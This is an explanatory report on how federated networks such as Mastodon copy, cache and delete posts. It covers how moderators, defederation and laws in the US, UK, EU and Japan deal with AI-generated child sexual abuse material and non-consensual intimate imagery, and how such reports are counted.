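# Enforcement against AI-generated sexual abuse imagery on decentralized social networks

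## How federated networks copy, store and delete posts

A federated social network is a group of separately run websites that exchange posts, so a person with an account on one site can follow, answer and repost people on the others. *Navigating Decentralized Online Social Networks* (Jeong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares the arrangement to email, where people write to each other across providers and no provider runs the whole system. The best-known program for running such a site is Mastodon, which works roughly like Twitter. Each site is a server (Mastodon users often say "instance"), and the network they form is called the Fediverse.

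A company that runs a social network can delete an image across the whole network and ban the person who posted it, but nobody can do this across the Fediverse. This matters most for sexual abuse imagery, which includes child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning imagery of the sexual abuse or exploitation of children, and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a person, real or fabricated, shared without consent. AI can now generate both, so a moderator may face an image that did not exist an hour earlier. Servers copy generated images the same way they copy photographs, and the path an image takes between servers largely determines who can remove it.

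### The servers and the people who run them

A user signs up on one server, the home server, which holds the account and the original of everything the user posts. To that user, every other server is a remote server. Servers communicate through ActivityPub, a protocol that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, adopted as a formal Recommendation in January 2018. W3C's *ActivityPub* defines a small set of messages, called activities, that servers send each other, including Create for a new post, Follow, Announce for a repost (a "boost" on Mastodon) and Delete. If Ben on server B wants to follow Ana on server A, B sends A a Follow. Unless Ana approves followers by hand, A accepts automatically and from then on sends her new posts to B. Other programs, including Pixelfed for photographs and PeerTube for video, use the same protocol, so a post can cross from one kind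 of site to another.

Estimates of the fediverse's size differ, partly because nobody has a full list of servers. *Growth of the Fediverse (20260802)* (2026), a forum post that compiles figures from two trackers, gives Mastodon 836,360 monthly active users on 2 August 2026 according to Fediverse Observer and 966,610 according to FediDB. The totals for 17 programs, including Mastodon, are about 1.11 million and 1.34 million respectively. Its author thinks FediDB's counts are too high, and left one blogging program out of the highlights because bots had overrun it. By Fediverse Observer's count, Mastodon has grown by about a fifth in a year but is still 69% below its peak of 2.7 million.

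Server counts are older or less reliable. A Fediverse Observer post on ioc.exchange from about August 2025 lists 20,203 servers with 16.6 million accounts, of which 973,686 were active. In the previous ten hours, the tracker had found 137 new servers and lost 46. *43 Mastodon Statistics for 2026* (2026), compiled by the marketing site Marketful, puts Mastodon alone at more than 10,000 servers in April 2026. The 2025 figures give an average of about 48 active users per server, but server sizes vary widely. The San Francisco Bay Area server sfba.social had 39,314 accounts at the end of 2025 and pays its hosting bills from donations.

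A server's administrator rents the machine, installs the software, sets the rules and has access to the database. A moderator handles complaints and acts on accounts and posts through the software's moderation pages. On a small server, one person does both jobs. The non-profit that develops Mastodon does not supervise this work. According to its annual report, it grew from three full-time employees to just over six in 2024.

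IFTAS (Independent Federated Trust and Safety), a nonprofit that supports moderators of federated servers, surveys them each year. Its *Behind the Numbers* describes the people who respond to reports and answer legal requests as mostly unpaid and overstretched. According to IFTAS's *The 2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Report Is Here* (2026), one in five administrators and moderators reported trauma or exhaustion, and most services lacked the legal or procedural safeguards they would need. Spam had overtaken CSAM as the top concern for most teams.

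IFTAS's *Social Web Trust Safety Needs Assessment Report 2025* (2026) puts the ratio of moderators to active accounts at 1 to 3,500, compared with 1 to 1,200 previously. IFTAS says the change could come from moderators leaving, growth in accounts, or a different mix of services in the data. The ratio can't describe the Fediverse as a whole, where the average server has about 48 active users and normally at least one person in charge. It probably describes the larger services that answered the survey. Those services also receive most reports, so their moderators are under strain even if it is uncertain whether the ratio has worsened.

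### One image, four servers

Suppose Ana, on server A, posts a public image. She has followers on servers B and C.

Ana's server, A, saves the post in its database and the image file in its storage. It then finds out which servers her followers are on and sends each one a Create message. Under a late draft of the standard (W3C, 2017), the sender should try again if the network fails, waiting longer between attempts. To save traffic, A can send server B a single message for all of Ana's followers there.

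According to Mastodon's protocol documentation, a Mastodon server that receives a Create message turns it into a post and saves the post in its own database. The message contains the text and the image's web address, which B uses to download its own copy of the image. C does the same. Three servers, under three administrators, now hold the image, though nobody on B or C uploaded it.

Then Ben, on B, boosts the post. B sends an Announce to the servers of Ben's followers, including server D. Nobody on D follows Ana, and D may never have had contact with A. D fetches the post from A, saves it, and downloads the image. Jeong and colleagues call this on-demand replication, in which a post goes only to servers with an interested audience. A's copy remains authoritative, and the others are caches.

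Servers copy posts from one another whether or not they agree about what is acceptable. Bin Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, cite the arrival of gab.social, whose hate speech quickly spread to servers with quite different rules. An administrator can keep out everything from a server by defederating from it beforehand. Otherwise, a remote post gets in when even one local user follows someone who posted or shared it.

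Server A keeps a post until somebody deletes it. On other servers, how long the copies last depends on the software and its settings, and the text and image are kept for separate periods. Mastodon has a setting for how long to keep media from other servers. It is blank by default, which means the server keeps the files indefinitely, according to *mastodon content retention settings*, an undated guide from the hosting company Masto.host. Masto.host clears these files after seven days on the servers it hosts, and suggests 30 days or a manual clean-up to everyone else. The manual command, which Mastodon documents for administrators, removes files older than seven days by default. *Media Caching* describes a nightly job in GoToSocial, a competing program, that by default clears remote media more than a week old.

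Clearing the cache is a poor substitute for moderation, though, because the post stays in the database with the image's original address. If a local user opens the post, Mastodon tries to download the file again. If A still has the image, D gets it back. If A has deleted it, the download fails and the image stays off D's storage. Deletion at the source therefore eventually takes effect on servers that clear their caches often, even if no delete message arrives, but not on servers that keep the default setting.

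Copies of the text last even longer. Mastodon has a retention setting for remote posts, which is also blank. Masto.host advises against using it because it would erase every old remote post, including ones that local users had bookmarked or replied to.

Many administrators keep media with an outside storage provider and serve it through a content delivery network, which holds further copies of files near the people requesting them. Mastodon's *object storage* guide explains that these networks can cache media files because reading them needs no login. A file deleted from the server's own storage can therefore stay reachable for a while at the same address.

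### Deleting the image

Suppose someone complains about Ana's image and A's moderator agrees to remove it. If the moderator deletes the post, A removes the record and the file. The moderator can also suspend Ana's account, which hides all her posts and uploads from the public at once. According to Mastodon's moderation guide, suspended data stays available to administrators for 30 days in case the account is reinstated, but an administrator can erase it sooner.

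This deals with the copy on server A. To remove the other copies, A sends a Delete message to the servers it thinks have the post. W3C says a server that receives one "SHOULD" remove its copy and may leave a marker, called a Tombstone, in its place. In standards of this kind, "SHOULD" is a strong recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason, unlike "MUST", which is a requirement. W3C also notes that the protocol cannot enforce deletion on a remote server. *The Delete Activity And It's Misconceptions*, a post on a developers' forum, argues that the name misleads newcomers because, between servers, the message really means that a cached copy is out of date.

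In the ordinary case it works. Mastodon removes a post from its database when a valid Delete arrives, and a Mastodon server that shuts down properly can send account deletions to every server it knows, which by Mastodon's account leaves next to no cache behind. The failures come in several forms:

- The receiving software doesn't comply. In *hubzilla won't delete-activity-inbox on server 2 server communication (activitypub w3c compliment)*, a user complains that a post deleted on Mastodon stayed online on Hubzilla, another Fediverse program.
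- A doesn't know about the copy. D got the post through Ben's boost, and Ben's list of followers is B's business. In a forum thread, *Who should I send Delete activities to?*, a developer asks how the message could reach such a server, and the answer is that reliable deletion is impossible, because anyone can fetch a public post without identifying themselves. What remains is "best effort": send the message to every server A knows. B can also pass the Delete along to the followers of whoever boosted the post, and Mastodon does something of this kind, but that depends on B.
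- The message gets lost because D is offline for longer than A keeps trying.
- A disappears without sending anything. Mastodon gives other administrators a command that checks whether remote accounts still exist and removes the dead ones, but it skips any account whose server does not answer. A vanished server is exactly such a case.
- A's administrator doesn't want to delete the image, or posted it.

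That last case matters most for abuse imagery, and B's moderator can act on it without A's consent. The moderator can delete B's copy, suspend Ana's account as seen from B, or have B refuse all media files from A. According to Mastodon's guide, moderation is always local, so a moderator can affect only the copy on their own server. B's moderator also cannot send a Delete on A's behalf, because receiving servers should accept one only from the owner of the post. Without this restriction, a hostile server could delete every post on the network.

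B does have authority over Ben, a local user, and can cancel his boost. D then gets a message withdrawing the boost but keeps its copy of Ana's post, which is separate from the boost.

| Who acts | Copy on A (original) | Copy on B | Copy on C | Copy on D (via the boost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's moderator | Removes it | Can request removal | Can request removal | Can request removal if the message reaches D |
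| B's moderator | Can report it to A | Removes it | No power | Can withdraw the boost, not the copy |
| C's moderator | Can report it to A | No power | Removes it | No power |
| D's moderator | Can report it to A | No power | No power | Removes it |

On a central platform the table would have one row and one entry. The company may hold dozens of physical copies in different data centres, but it owns all of them, and one moderator's decision removes them together, along with the reposts. (Neither system can remove copies that users have saved to their own devices.) A single authority can also pay for automated moderation, an advantage that Bin Zia and colleagues stress. They note that Facebook used machine learning to identify 97% of what it removed as hate speech, while Fediverse administrators are often volunteers with little time or computing power who control only the data on their own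 servers. In the Fediverse the same image may need four decisions by four people, each of whom has to find and review it. Bluesky and Nostr, two other decentralized networks, divide hosting and moderation differently and have different versions of this problem.

### How a report travels

Moderators mostly learn of an image when a user files a report about an account or particular posts, which goes into the moderators' queue. According to *Staying safe*, the server ecoevo.social's guide for its users, the user picks a reason, such as spam or a breach of the server's rules, then selects the posts concerned and adds a comment. The reported person is not notified.

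Hachyderm (2024), a Mastodon server whose moderators publish guides to the software, explains that someone reporting an account on another server can decide whether the report goes to local or remote moderators. Say Dana on D reports Ana's image. D's moderators get the report and can delete D's copy. If Dana also chooses to forward the report, D sends A a message called a Flag, which lists the account and the posts and includes Dana's comment. Mastodon sends the Flag in the server's name rather than Dana's. GoToSocial does the same, to protect the person reporting from harassment.

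Forwarding sends the report to the only people who can remove the original, but they may be the people who posted it, or friendly to them. Dana's identity is only partly protected, because a small server may have few people who could have sent the report, and her comment may reveal who she is.

Nothing goes to B or C. As Hachyderm points out, Mastodon does not share reports or moderation decisions between servers. Unless moderators communicate some other way, B's moderators can't know that D found the image abusive, and D's moderators can't know whether A did anything. If Dana chose not to forward her report, D's moderators can't forward it later. They have to file a new one, and they can't add any followers-only posts or direct messages that hers included.

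The system also relies on people being willing to report posts. Hachyderm's guide observes that people who have to report harm done to themselves are harmed again by reporting it. Someone whose face appears in a fabricated sexual image has to find the post, open it and select it, possibly on several servers in turn.

Direct messages are the hardest posts for moderators to see. A direct message on Mastodon is an ordinary post whose only recipients are the people it mentions, and servers send it with the same Create message. Mastodon does not encrypt direct messages end to end, so the text and any images are stored unencrypted on the sender's server and each recipient's server, where an administrator with database access could read them. Moderators rarely see them, because the moderation pages show a direct message only when a participant attaches it to a report. If both participants want the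 image, neither will report it, and the administrators of their servers may be storing it without knowing.

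## Kinds of synthetic abuse material and how laws treat them

A moderator reviewing a report has to decide what kind of image it concerns, and often can't tell from a generated file alone. Which law applies depends on whether the image shows a real child, whether any adult shown consented, and which country the copy is stored in. The four moderators who hold copies of Ana's image could therefore each correctly reach a different conclusion.

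### CSAM, NCII and four kinds of synthetic image

US federal statutes still use the term "child pornography", meaning a visual depiction of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. Judges and child-protection groups increasingly write "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM) instead, because "abuse" describes what the picture records. The newer term is also used more loosely, including for AI-generated images that US law does not punish. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives the CSAM reports that American companies must file, uses it for AI-generated images in its *Generative AI (GAI)*.

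*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) defines synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as computer-generated intimate images of real people made without their consent. An image of an invented adult isn't NCII, however explicit, because there is no real person whose consent is needed. A sexual image of a child is child sexual abuse material (CSAM) regardless of who made it, because a child cannot consent.

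Synthetic material, meaning imagery that AI has generated or altered, comes in four kinds that matter legally:

- Wholly generated realistic images look like photographs but show nobody in particular. The ones at issue here show a child.
- Altered images of a real child start from a photograph of that child, which may be an innocent one.
- Altered images of an identifiable adult come from the same process, and are NCII if the adult did not agree.
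- Drawn or stylized images, such as cartoons and manga, are ones that nobody would take for a photograph. A person or a model may have made them.

The hardest distinction to make is between an invented child and a real one. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that assesses CSAM and supplies lists of it to companies, often sees new imagery of well-known victims from models that offenders trained on their pictures, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. A moderator who doesn't recognize the victim would think the child was invented. Fakes of real children also seem to be increasing. In the first half of 2026, UK children filed 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These figures, from CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026), include ordinary image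 editing as well as AI.

### The four test cases

Using the same four files each time makes it easier to compare the tools and the laws. The files differ in their legal category and in whether a database already holds them, usually as a hash, a short fingerprint that lets software recognize a copy.

- The known photograph shows the abuse of a real child, and its hash is already on the lists. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts check an image at least three times before adding it, and by the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.
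- The generated image is realistic, shows a child who doesn't exist, and is new today. No database holds it.
- The altered photograph shows an identifiable adult in a sexual scene that never happened. No database holds it unless somebody, usually the person shown, has submitted it.
- The drawing shows a child character and is plainly not a photograph. IWF keeps illegal images of this type on a list of their own.

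Once an IWF analyst judges a realistic AI-generated image to be criminal, its hash goes on the same list as those of photographs, and later copies count as known images.

### The United States: a real child, or obscenity

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court let states ban the sale of CSAM even when it isn't obscene, because each copy records a child's abuse and does further harm as it circulates. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) let them ban possession at home too. Possessing or sharing a known photograph of child sexual abuse is therefore a crime.

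Both rulings rest on there being a real victim. In 1996 Congress went further and banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Court struck that ban down. The government had offered four reasons for it:

- Offenders could use the images to seduce children. The Court answered that the government can't ban speech fit for adults because children might get hold of it.
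- The images could encourage offenders to act. The Court saw only a remote connection between the images and any resulting abuse.
- Banning them would help to close the market for real CSAM. The Court found this implausible, since if computer images were a good substitute, few people would risk prosecution by abusing real children.
- Prosecutors would struggle to prove that a real image was real. The Court answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

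In 2003 Congress passed a narrower law, section 1466A of the federal criminal code. It covers depictions of any kind, including drawings, even if the child depicted does not exist, but the image must be obscene. Under the Supreme Court's test, an image is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to prurient interest, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A jury applies that test after the fact, so a volunteer moderator has to guess what a jury would decide, though for much of this material the guess won't be difficult.

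The same 2003 act redefined child pornography to include computer images "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor, which is hard to reconcile with the 2002 ruling. Prosecutors in the main AI case used the obscenity statute instead.

In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, generated hundreds of images of children with an AI model on his laptop and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing, transferring and possessing obscene images. The district judge dismissed the possession charge. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed, relying on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects the possession of obscene material at home. Judge Lee (2026) wrote that the court had concerns about the line drawn in older cases but was not free to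 change it.

The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's laptop and software had crossed state lines, but the judges agreed with the trial court that the film reels in *Stanley* almost certainly had too. It then argued that *Stanley* covers only adult material, but the judges replied that the ruling depended on where the films were kept, not on what they showed. The remaining question was whether a generated image is closer to real CSAM, which states may ban even at home. The government had conceded that no actual child could be linked to the images. According to the full opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), its remaining arguments were ones the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002.

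The new technology has strengthened the argument about proof more than the others. Justice Thomas acknowledged in 2002 that the government might have a compelling interest in banning some lawful images if technology ever made it impossible to prosecute real abuse. Lee, joined by one colleague, wrote separately that some experts say this may have happened, and asked the Supreme Court for guidance. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) also calls on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The claim that viewing such images leads people to abuse children is weaker. The judges reviewed the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

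The concession left another argument untested. In its 2002 ruling, the court assumed that making a computer image harms nobody, which is harder to defend when the image comes from a model trained on photographs of real victims.

*Anderegg* changes little for people who run servers. It protects keeping obscene images at home, in one part of the country, and leaves the production and distribution charges in place. *Stanley* does not give anyone a right to send such material across state lines or to have others supply it. A Mastodon server that stores a post and passes it on seems much closer to a distributor than to someone keeping a film at home, although the *Anderegg* opinion does not discuss cached copies.

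Drawings fall under the same statute. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the defendant argued that his anime images showed no real children. The Eighth Circuit answered that the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the case in March 2026, and their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) describes the image as a hand-drawn cartoon of no real or real-looking person.

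The law treats altered images differently because they involve a real person. In its 2002 ruling, the Supreme Court did not rule on a separate federal ban on "morphed" pictures of real children, but said these are closer to the images in *Ferber*. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish an altered sexual image of an adult without their consent.

### The United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan

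UK law classifies an image by its appearance. The 1978 and 1988 statutes on indecent photographs of children apply to generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs. Drawings and other non-photographic images fall under section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. A British moderator therefore doesn't need to know whether the child exists, which makes this judgment much easier than it is for an American moderator. Sharing an altered sexual photograph of an adult without consent is also a crime, and Medeiros and colleagues count UK law among the more comprehensive because it covers people who generate such images as well. Britain also bans people from modifying or sharing AI models built for making child abuse imagery, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*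 (2026).

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse covers "realistic images" of children, but lets member states exempt some images that people make and keep only for their own use. IWF finds that legal definitions of CSAM vary across the EU and that AI-generated material is not illegal in every member state. A revised directive would criminalize producing and sharing AI-generated CSAM. EU legislators were still negotiating new laws in March 2026, when IWF published *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026), and IWF was still urging them to act in October. Each country mostly sets its own rules on drawings. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalize, by June 2027, sharing altered images of adults without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm.

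Japan's child pornography law dates from 1999, and a 2014 amendment made it a crime to possess such material for sexual purposes. In 2020 Japan's Supreme Court upheld a conviction over computer graphics made from photographs of a real girl. The law does not cover images of invented children, whether realistic or drawn, so prosecutors have to rely on the Penal Code's ban on distributing obscene material. They have used that ban and defamation law against sexual deepfakes of adults.

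| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known photograph | Crime to hold or share | Crime to hold or share | Crime to hold or share | Crime to share, or to hold for sexual purposes |
| Generated image | Crime to make or share if obscene; *Anderegg* protects keeping it at home | Same as a photograph | Depends on the member state | Outside the child pornography law; obscenity law may apply to sharing |
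| Altered photograph of an adult | Crime to publish | Crime to make or share | Member states must criminalize harmful sharing by June 2027 | Defamation or obscenity law |
| Drawing | Crime to make, share or receive if obscene | Crime to hold if it meets the 2009 Act's test | Mostly left to member states | Lawful unless obscene |

### The same file on four servers

Suppose server A is in Japan, B in the UK, C in the United States and D in an EU country, and Ana posts the drawing on A. A's rules allow it, and so does Japanese law if the drawing isn't obscene. Ben, who uses B, follows Ana, so B downloads a copy within moments. B's administrator uploaded nothing and may not know about the file, but it is now in B's storage and is criminal to possess in Britain if it meets the test in the 2009 Act. UK law gives a defence to people who had not seen the image and had no cause to suspect it was illegal,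 but that defence is hard to maintain once a report about the image reaches the moderation queue.

B's moderator can delete both the post and the file, so that B doesn't fetch the drawing again, and can report the post to A, whose moderators have no legal reason to act. C's administrator has to consider whether an American jury would find the drawing obscene. On D, whether the drawing is legal depends on the country.

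In Britain a generated image is as illegal as a photograph. In the United States it is illegal only if a court finds it obscene, and Japan's child pornography law doesn't cover it. An administrator who receives an image can't be sure which rule applies, because in Japan and the United States that depends on whether the child is real, and the file doesn't show that. IWF analysts used to look for an overly polished finish, but in 2025 they were also seeing AI images that were grainy, badly lit and ordinary.

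Assigning a server to one country is a simplification. If an administrator lives in Leeds, rents a machine in Finland and keeps the media files with an American storage company, three countries have some claim over one cached image. Of the four test cases, only the known photograph is criminal to share in all four places under laws written for that purpose. It is also the only one that a hash list can find.

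### How much AI-generated material there is

IWF's counts are the more reliable guide, because its analysts assess each item. In 2025 they found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos that were criminal under UK law, 14% more than in 2024, plus 82 non-photographic ones. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, which IWF links to new open-source video models. Since IWF assessed 15,036 items over the two years, still images must have fallen from roughly 7,000 to 4,586, which was 1% of the 449,298 abuse images IWF recorded in 2025.

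The number of still images IWF finds has since risen again. IWF (2026) announced in October that it had found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) compares this with 4,512 for 2025, slightly below the 4,586 in IWF's annual data. On either baseline the increase is about 40%, in half the time, though the half-year total is still slightly below IWF's total for 2024. All these counts depend partly on where analysts look and what the public sends them, so the amount in circulation could be changing differently.

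NCMEC's totals are far larger. Its CyberTipline, which takes reports of child sexual exploitation from companies and the public, received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Many people have misread these as counts of AI-generated images. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported a total of 485,000 for the first half of that year, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports.

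Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, written in January 2026 in response to a Bloomberg investigation, traces the confusion over these statistics to a "Generative AI" checkbox on the CyberTipline form. Companies tick it when a user generates an abusive image, requests one in a prompt, or uploads an existing abuse image as part of a prompt, and also when the company itself finds old abuse material in data it meant to train a model on. Amazon's reports were all of this last kind. None concerned AI-generated material, and the letter describes them as matches to known CSAM of real victims.

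An Amazon spokesperson said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) that the company had deliberately set its scanning threshold too wide, which produced many false positives. Amazon later had people review the files behind all 1,098,047 of its training-data reports for 2025. They confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, and Amazon retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. NCMEC could not have noticed the errors because, by its account, the reports included neither the files nor their hashes.

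NCMEC's 1.5 million still includes about 1.1 million Amazon reports, though it now describes them separately. Without them, the breakdown in NCMEC's own figures looks like this:

- more than 145,000 reports of users using AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, without a text prompt
- more than 133,000 reports that mention AI but don't explain its role
- more than 30,000 reports of users trying to generate CSAM by uploading a file and typing a prompt
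- more than 12,000 reports from companies other than Amazon AI Services of CSAM in training data
- more than 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM
- more than 3,000 reports of other uses, such as exploitation through chat

NCMEC adds three of these groups together to get "more than 182,000 reports" of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made CSAM. The first group makes up four-fifths of that total, and an attempt may not have produced anything. The total is better evidence of what people try to do with AI services than of how many new images exist.

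A better guide is the number of files that NCMEC's own staff categorized as AI-generated, more than 158,000 between January 2023 and December 2025. The companies that submitted reports had marked only about 11,000 files that way. NCMEC's count doesn't depend on the checkbox, but it does depend on which files companies send and whether staff can still tell which are AI-generated. NCMEC labeled more than 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone, so even if all 158,000 had arrived that year, AI-generated files would have made up about 1%, about the same share as IWF found among its images.

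## Defederation: cutting off a server

When another server keeps sending illegal images, an administrator can block the whole server instead of having moderators judge each image. Fediverse users call this defederating. No other administrator has to agree. The block also works on newly generated images, because it depends on where a post comes from, not on what it shows.

### Blocking a server, and the milder options

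Defederation is one server's decision to stop exchanging content with another. In Mastodon, an administrator does this by adding a "domain block", a rule for everything that comes from one web domain, and setting its severity to "Suspend". According to Fedi.Tips' *How to block (defederate) a server on Mastodon*, the block also covers the domain's subdomains and works whatever Fediverse software the other server runs.

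Mastodon uses the word "suspend" for both single accounts and whole domains. Suspending a remote account removes its posts and files from the moderator's own server and makes it unfollow everyone there, but doesn't affect other accounts on the remote server. Suspending a domain does the same to every account on it, including any created later, according to Mastodon's moderation guide.

Limiting a server is milder than defederating from it. It hides the server's accounts from everyone except people who already follow them, though anyone can still find them by searching. Local users must approve follow requests from the limited server. This suits a server full of rude people but works badly for abuse imagery, because the posts and files keep arriving while fewer people see and report them.

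An administrator can also reject a server's media. Text still comes in, but no files do, including attached images, profile pictures and custom emoji. This addresses the legal problem of storing an image while letting people on the two servers keep talking to each other.

All of these assume that a server exchanges posts with every server it hasn't blocked, which is the default in most ActivityPub software, according to GoToSocial's *Federation modes*. Under allowlist federation, a server exchanges posts only with servers its administrator has approved. Diaspora, a federated network older than Mastodon, limited connections to a known set of servers, according to Jeong and colleagues. Mastodon offers allowlist federation as "limited federation mode", which also closes the server's public pages. Mastodon's developers intend the mode for private networks, such as a university's or a company's,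 and consider it contrary to the project's mission.

An allowlist is the only one of these measures that blocks the first image from an unknown server. Blocklists always lag somewhat because new servers open every day. However, an allowlist also keeps out well-run servers until somebody adds them, as Fedi.Tips' *Using allowlists on Mastodon servers through Limited Federation Mode* explains. It also doesn't stop an offender who has an account on an approved server.

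| Action | Posts | Image files | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit a server | Arrive, but mostly out of sight | Stored as usual | New ones from that server need approval |
| Reject a server's media | Text arrives | Refused | Unchanged |
| Suspend one remote account | Removes that account's posts | Removes that account's files | That account's are lost for good |
| Suspend a server (defederation) | Refused from every account | Refused from every account | All lost for good |
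| Allowlist federation | Accepted only from approved servers | Accepted only from approved servers | Only with approved servers |

### What happens when one server suspends another

Take Ana's image again, with the original on server A and copies on B, C and D, and suppose that C's administrator suspends A.

C deletes everything it holds from A except the usernames. GoToSocial's *Domain blocks* describes the steps in that program. The software marks every account it knows from the domain as suspended and removes most of the profile information. It clears follows, follow requests and bookmarks, then deletes the accounts' posts and finally their media. C's moderators can therefore remove Ana's image without finding it or knowing that it exists.

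The block also removes the follows between the two servers, in both directions. If C's administrator later lifts the block, Mastodon does not restore those follows, so C's users have to find and follow the same people again. Someone on C who followed a friend on A loses that connection over a dispute they may know nothing about.

From then on, C rejects A's posts, whatever route they take. Suppose a user on C follows Ben, and Ben boosts another of Ana's posts. C would normally fetch the post from A, but the block prevents this because the software checks the domain before fetching a post it hasn't seen. A domain block is therefore more reliable than deleting posts as they turn up.

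The block does not affect the copies on B and D, whose moderators may not know about it. It also applies to the domain rather than the image, so if somebody on B saves the image and posts it from their own account, C accepts the post because it comes from B.

Traffic in the other direction is harder to stop. By default, people on a suspended server can still view the public posts of the server that suspended them. This matters more for altered photographs than for most kinds of abuse, because someone on A can still view and alter the holiday pictures that people on C have posted publicly. An administrator can turn on what Mastodon calls secure mode, which requires other servers to identify themselves before fetching public posts, so that C can refuse A's requests. But secure mode uses more computing power, some Fediverse software doesn't fully support it, and anyone with a browser can still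 see the same posts on ordinary web pages.

### How servers use it, and with what effect

The non-profit behind Mastodon runs two servers, mastodon.social and mastodon.online. Under Mastodon's *Moderation Decisions and Appeals*, they may defederate from a server when the server itself is the source of the problem, for example if it shows a pattern of harmful behaviour. According to IFTAS, Threads, Meta's Twitter-like network that connects to the Fediverse, also blocks some servers because they have no privacy policy or don't comply with deletion requests. This gives servers a little more reason to follow ActivityPub's "SHOULD" on deletion, because one that ignores Delete messages risks losing its connection to a very large server.

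According to *Common Abuses on Mastodon*, a Stanford Cyber Policy Center primer that seems to date from 2023, servers in Europe and the United States often defederate from Japanese servers entirely to keep out images that are legal in Japan but may be illegal elsewhere. At the time, mastodon.social and other Western servers were blocking two of the largest Mastodon servers, both Japanese. Some administrators publish their blocklists, while others hide them so that people can't use them to find abusive servers.

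The best-known case involved Gab, a social network known for neo-Nazi content, and did not concern sexual imagery. In 2019 Gab moved to a modified copy of Mastodon's code and became the largest Mastodon server of the time. Administrators of other servers quickly blocked it without much coordination, as did the makers of several Mastodon apps. Each block protected only the users of that server or app. Some months later Gab cut itself off from the Fediverse. Its chief technology officer said this was because most of its users weren't using the connection.

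It is unclear whether defederation caused this. Gab's users may have ignored the rest of the Fediverse because most of it had blocked them, or because they had never wanted to talk to it. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing activity on Gab before and after the blocks with activity on similar servers that nobody had blocked, and Stanford's account has no such figures. The case does show that a server can keep operating after losing most of its connections.

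### The domain seizure of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the registration record for a Mastodon server's domain changed to point to nameservers that the US government uses for seized sites. The registry had also locked the record. Nameservers match a web address to the location of a machine, so whoever controls them decides where visitors end up. IFTAS's *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain* (2026), published the next day, attributes the seizure to the FBI and describes the server's content as explicit and potentially illegal.

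In the Swedish blog post *FBI stängde stor Mastodonsajt*, Anders_S (2026) calls the server large and argues that the raid had no effect on the Fediverse because most of it had been blocking the server for several years.

Neither account lists charges, names a defendant or establishes whether the images were photographs, drawings or AI-generated. The kind of image decides which US law applies, so the case does not yet show how American authorities treat synthetic material on the Fediverse. IFTAS based its confirmation on domain registration records, not on an FBI announcement. By contrast, the U.S. Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026), which announced in October the seizure of two other websites, specified both child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

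It is also unclear how much the FBI took. IFTAS refers to reports about "a domain and server", but the registration records confirm only the domain. If agents have only the domain, the files may still be on a rented machine. Losing the domain still seriously harms a Mastodon server, because other servers use it to identify accounts. Mastodon's configuration guide warns that after a change of domain, other servers will mistake existing accounts for new ones. An operator who reopened under another domain would start without followers. Existing blocks would not cover the new domain, so administrators would have to notice it and block it.

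Deleting a Mastodon server doesn't delete the copies of its posts on other servers, according to Masto.host's *Self destruct*. To request their deletion, the operator has to run a special command before shutting down, and it can take hours or even days to finish. An operator who loses a domain overnight is unlikely to have done this. Any server that was still exchanging posts with this one may therefore still hold its images, particularly if it uses Mastodon's default of never clearing remote media. Servers that had suspended the domain have nothing to clean up. This seems to be the most concrete benefit of defederation in this case, and IFTAS doesn't mention it.

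### IFTAS's argument that the system worked

IFTAS used the seizure to make a case for decentralized moderation, partly because it feared that reporters would treat one server as if it were the whole of Mastodon. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Mastodon is free software that anyone can run, so one operator's conduct doesn't reflect on the others. Blaming the network would be like blaming all of email for one spammer's domain.
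2. The network has no central off switch, but any administrator can cut another server off completely.
3. Administrators had done this to the seized server long before the police intervened, and 92.6% of the services that IFTAS monitors block it.
4. For the vast majority of people on the network, the server was therefore already invisible and out of reach.

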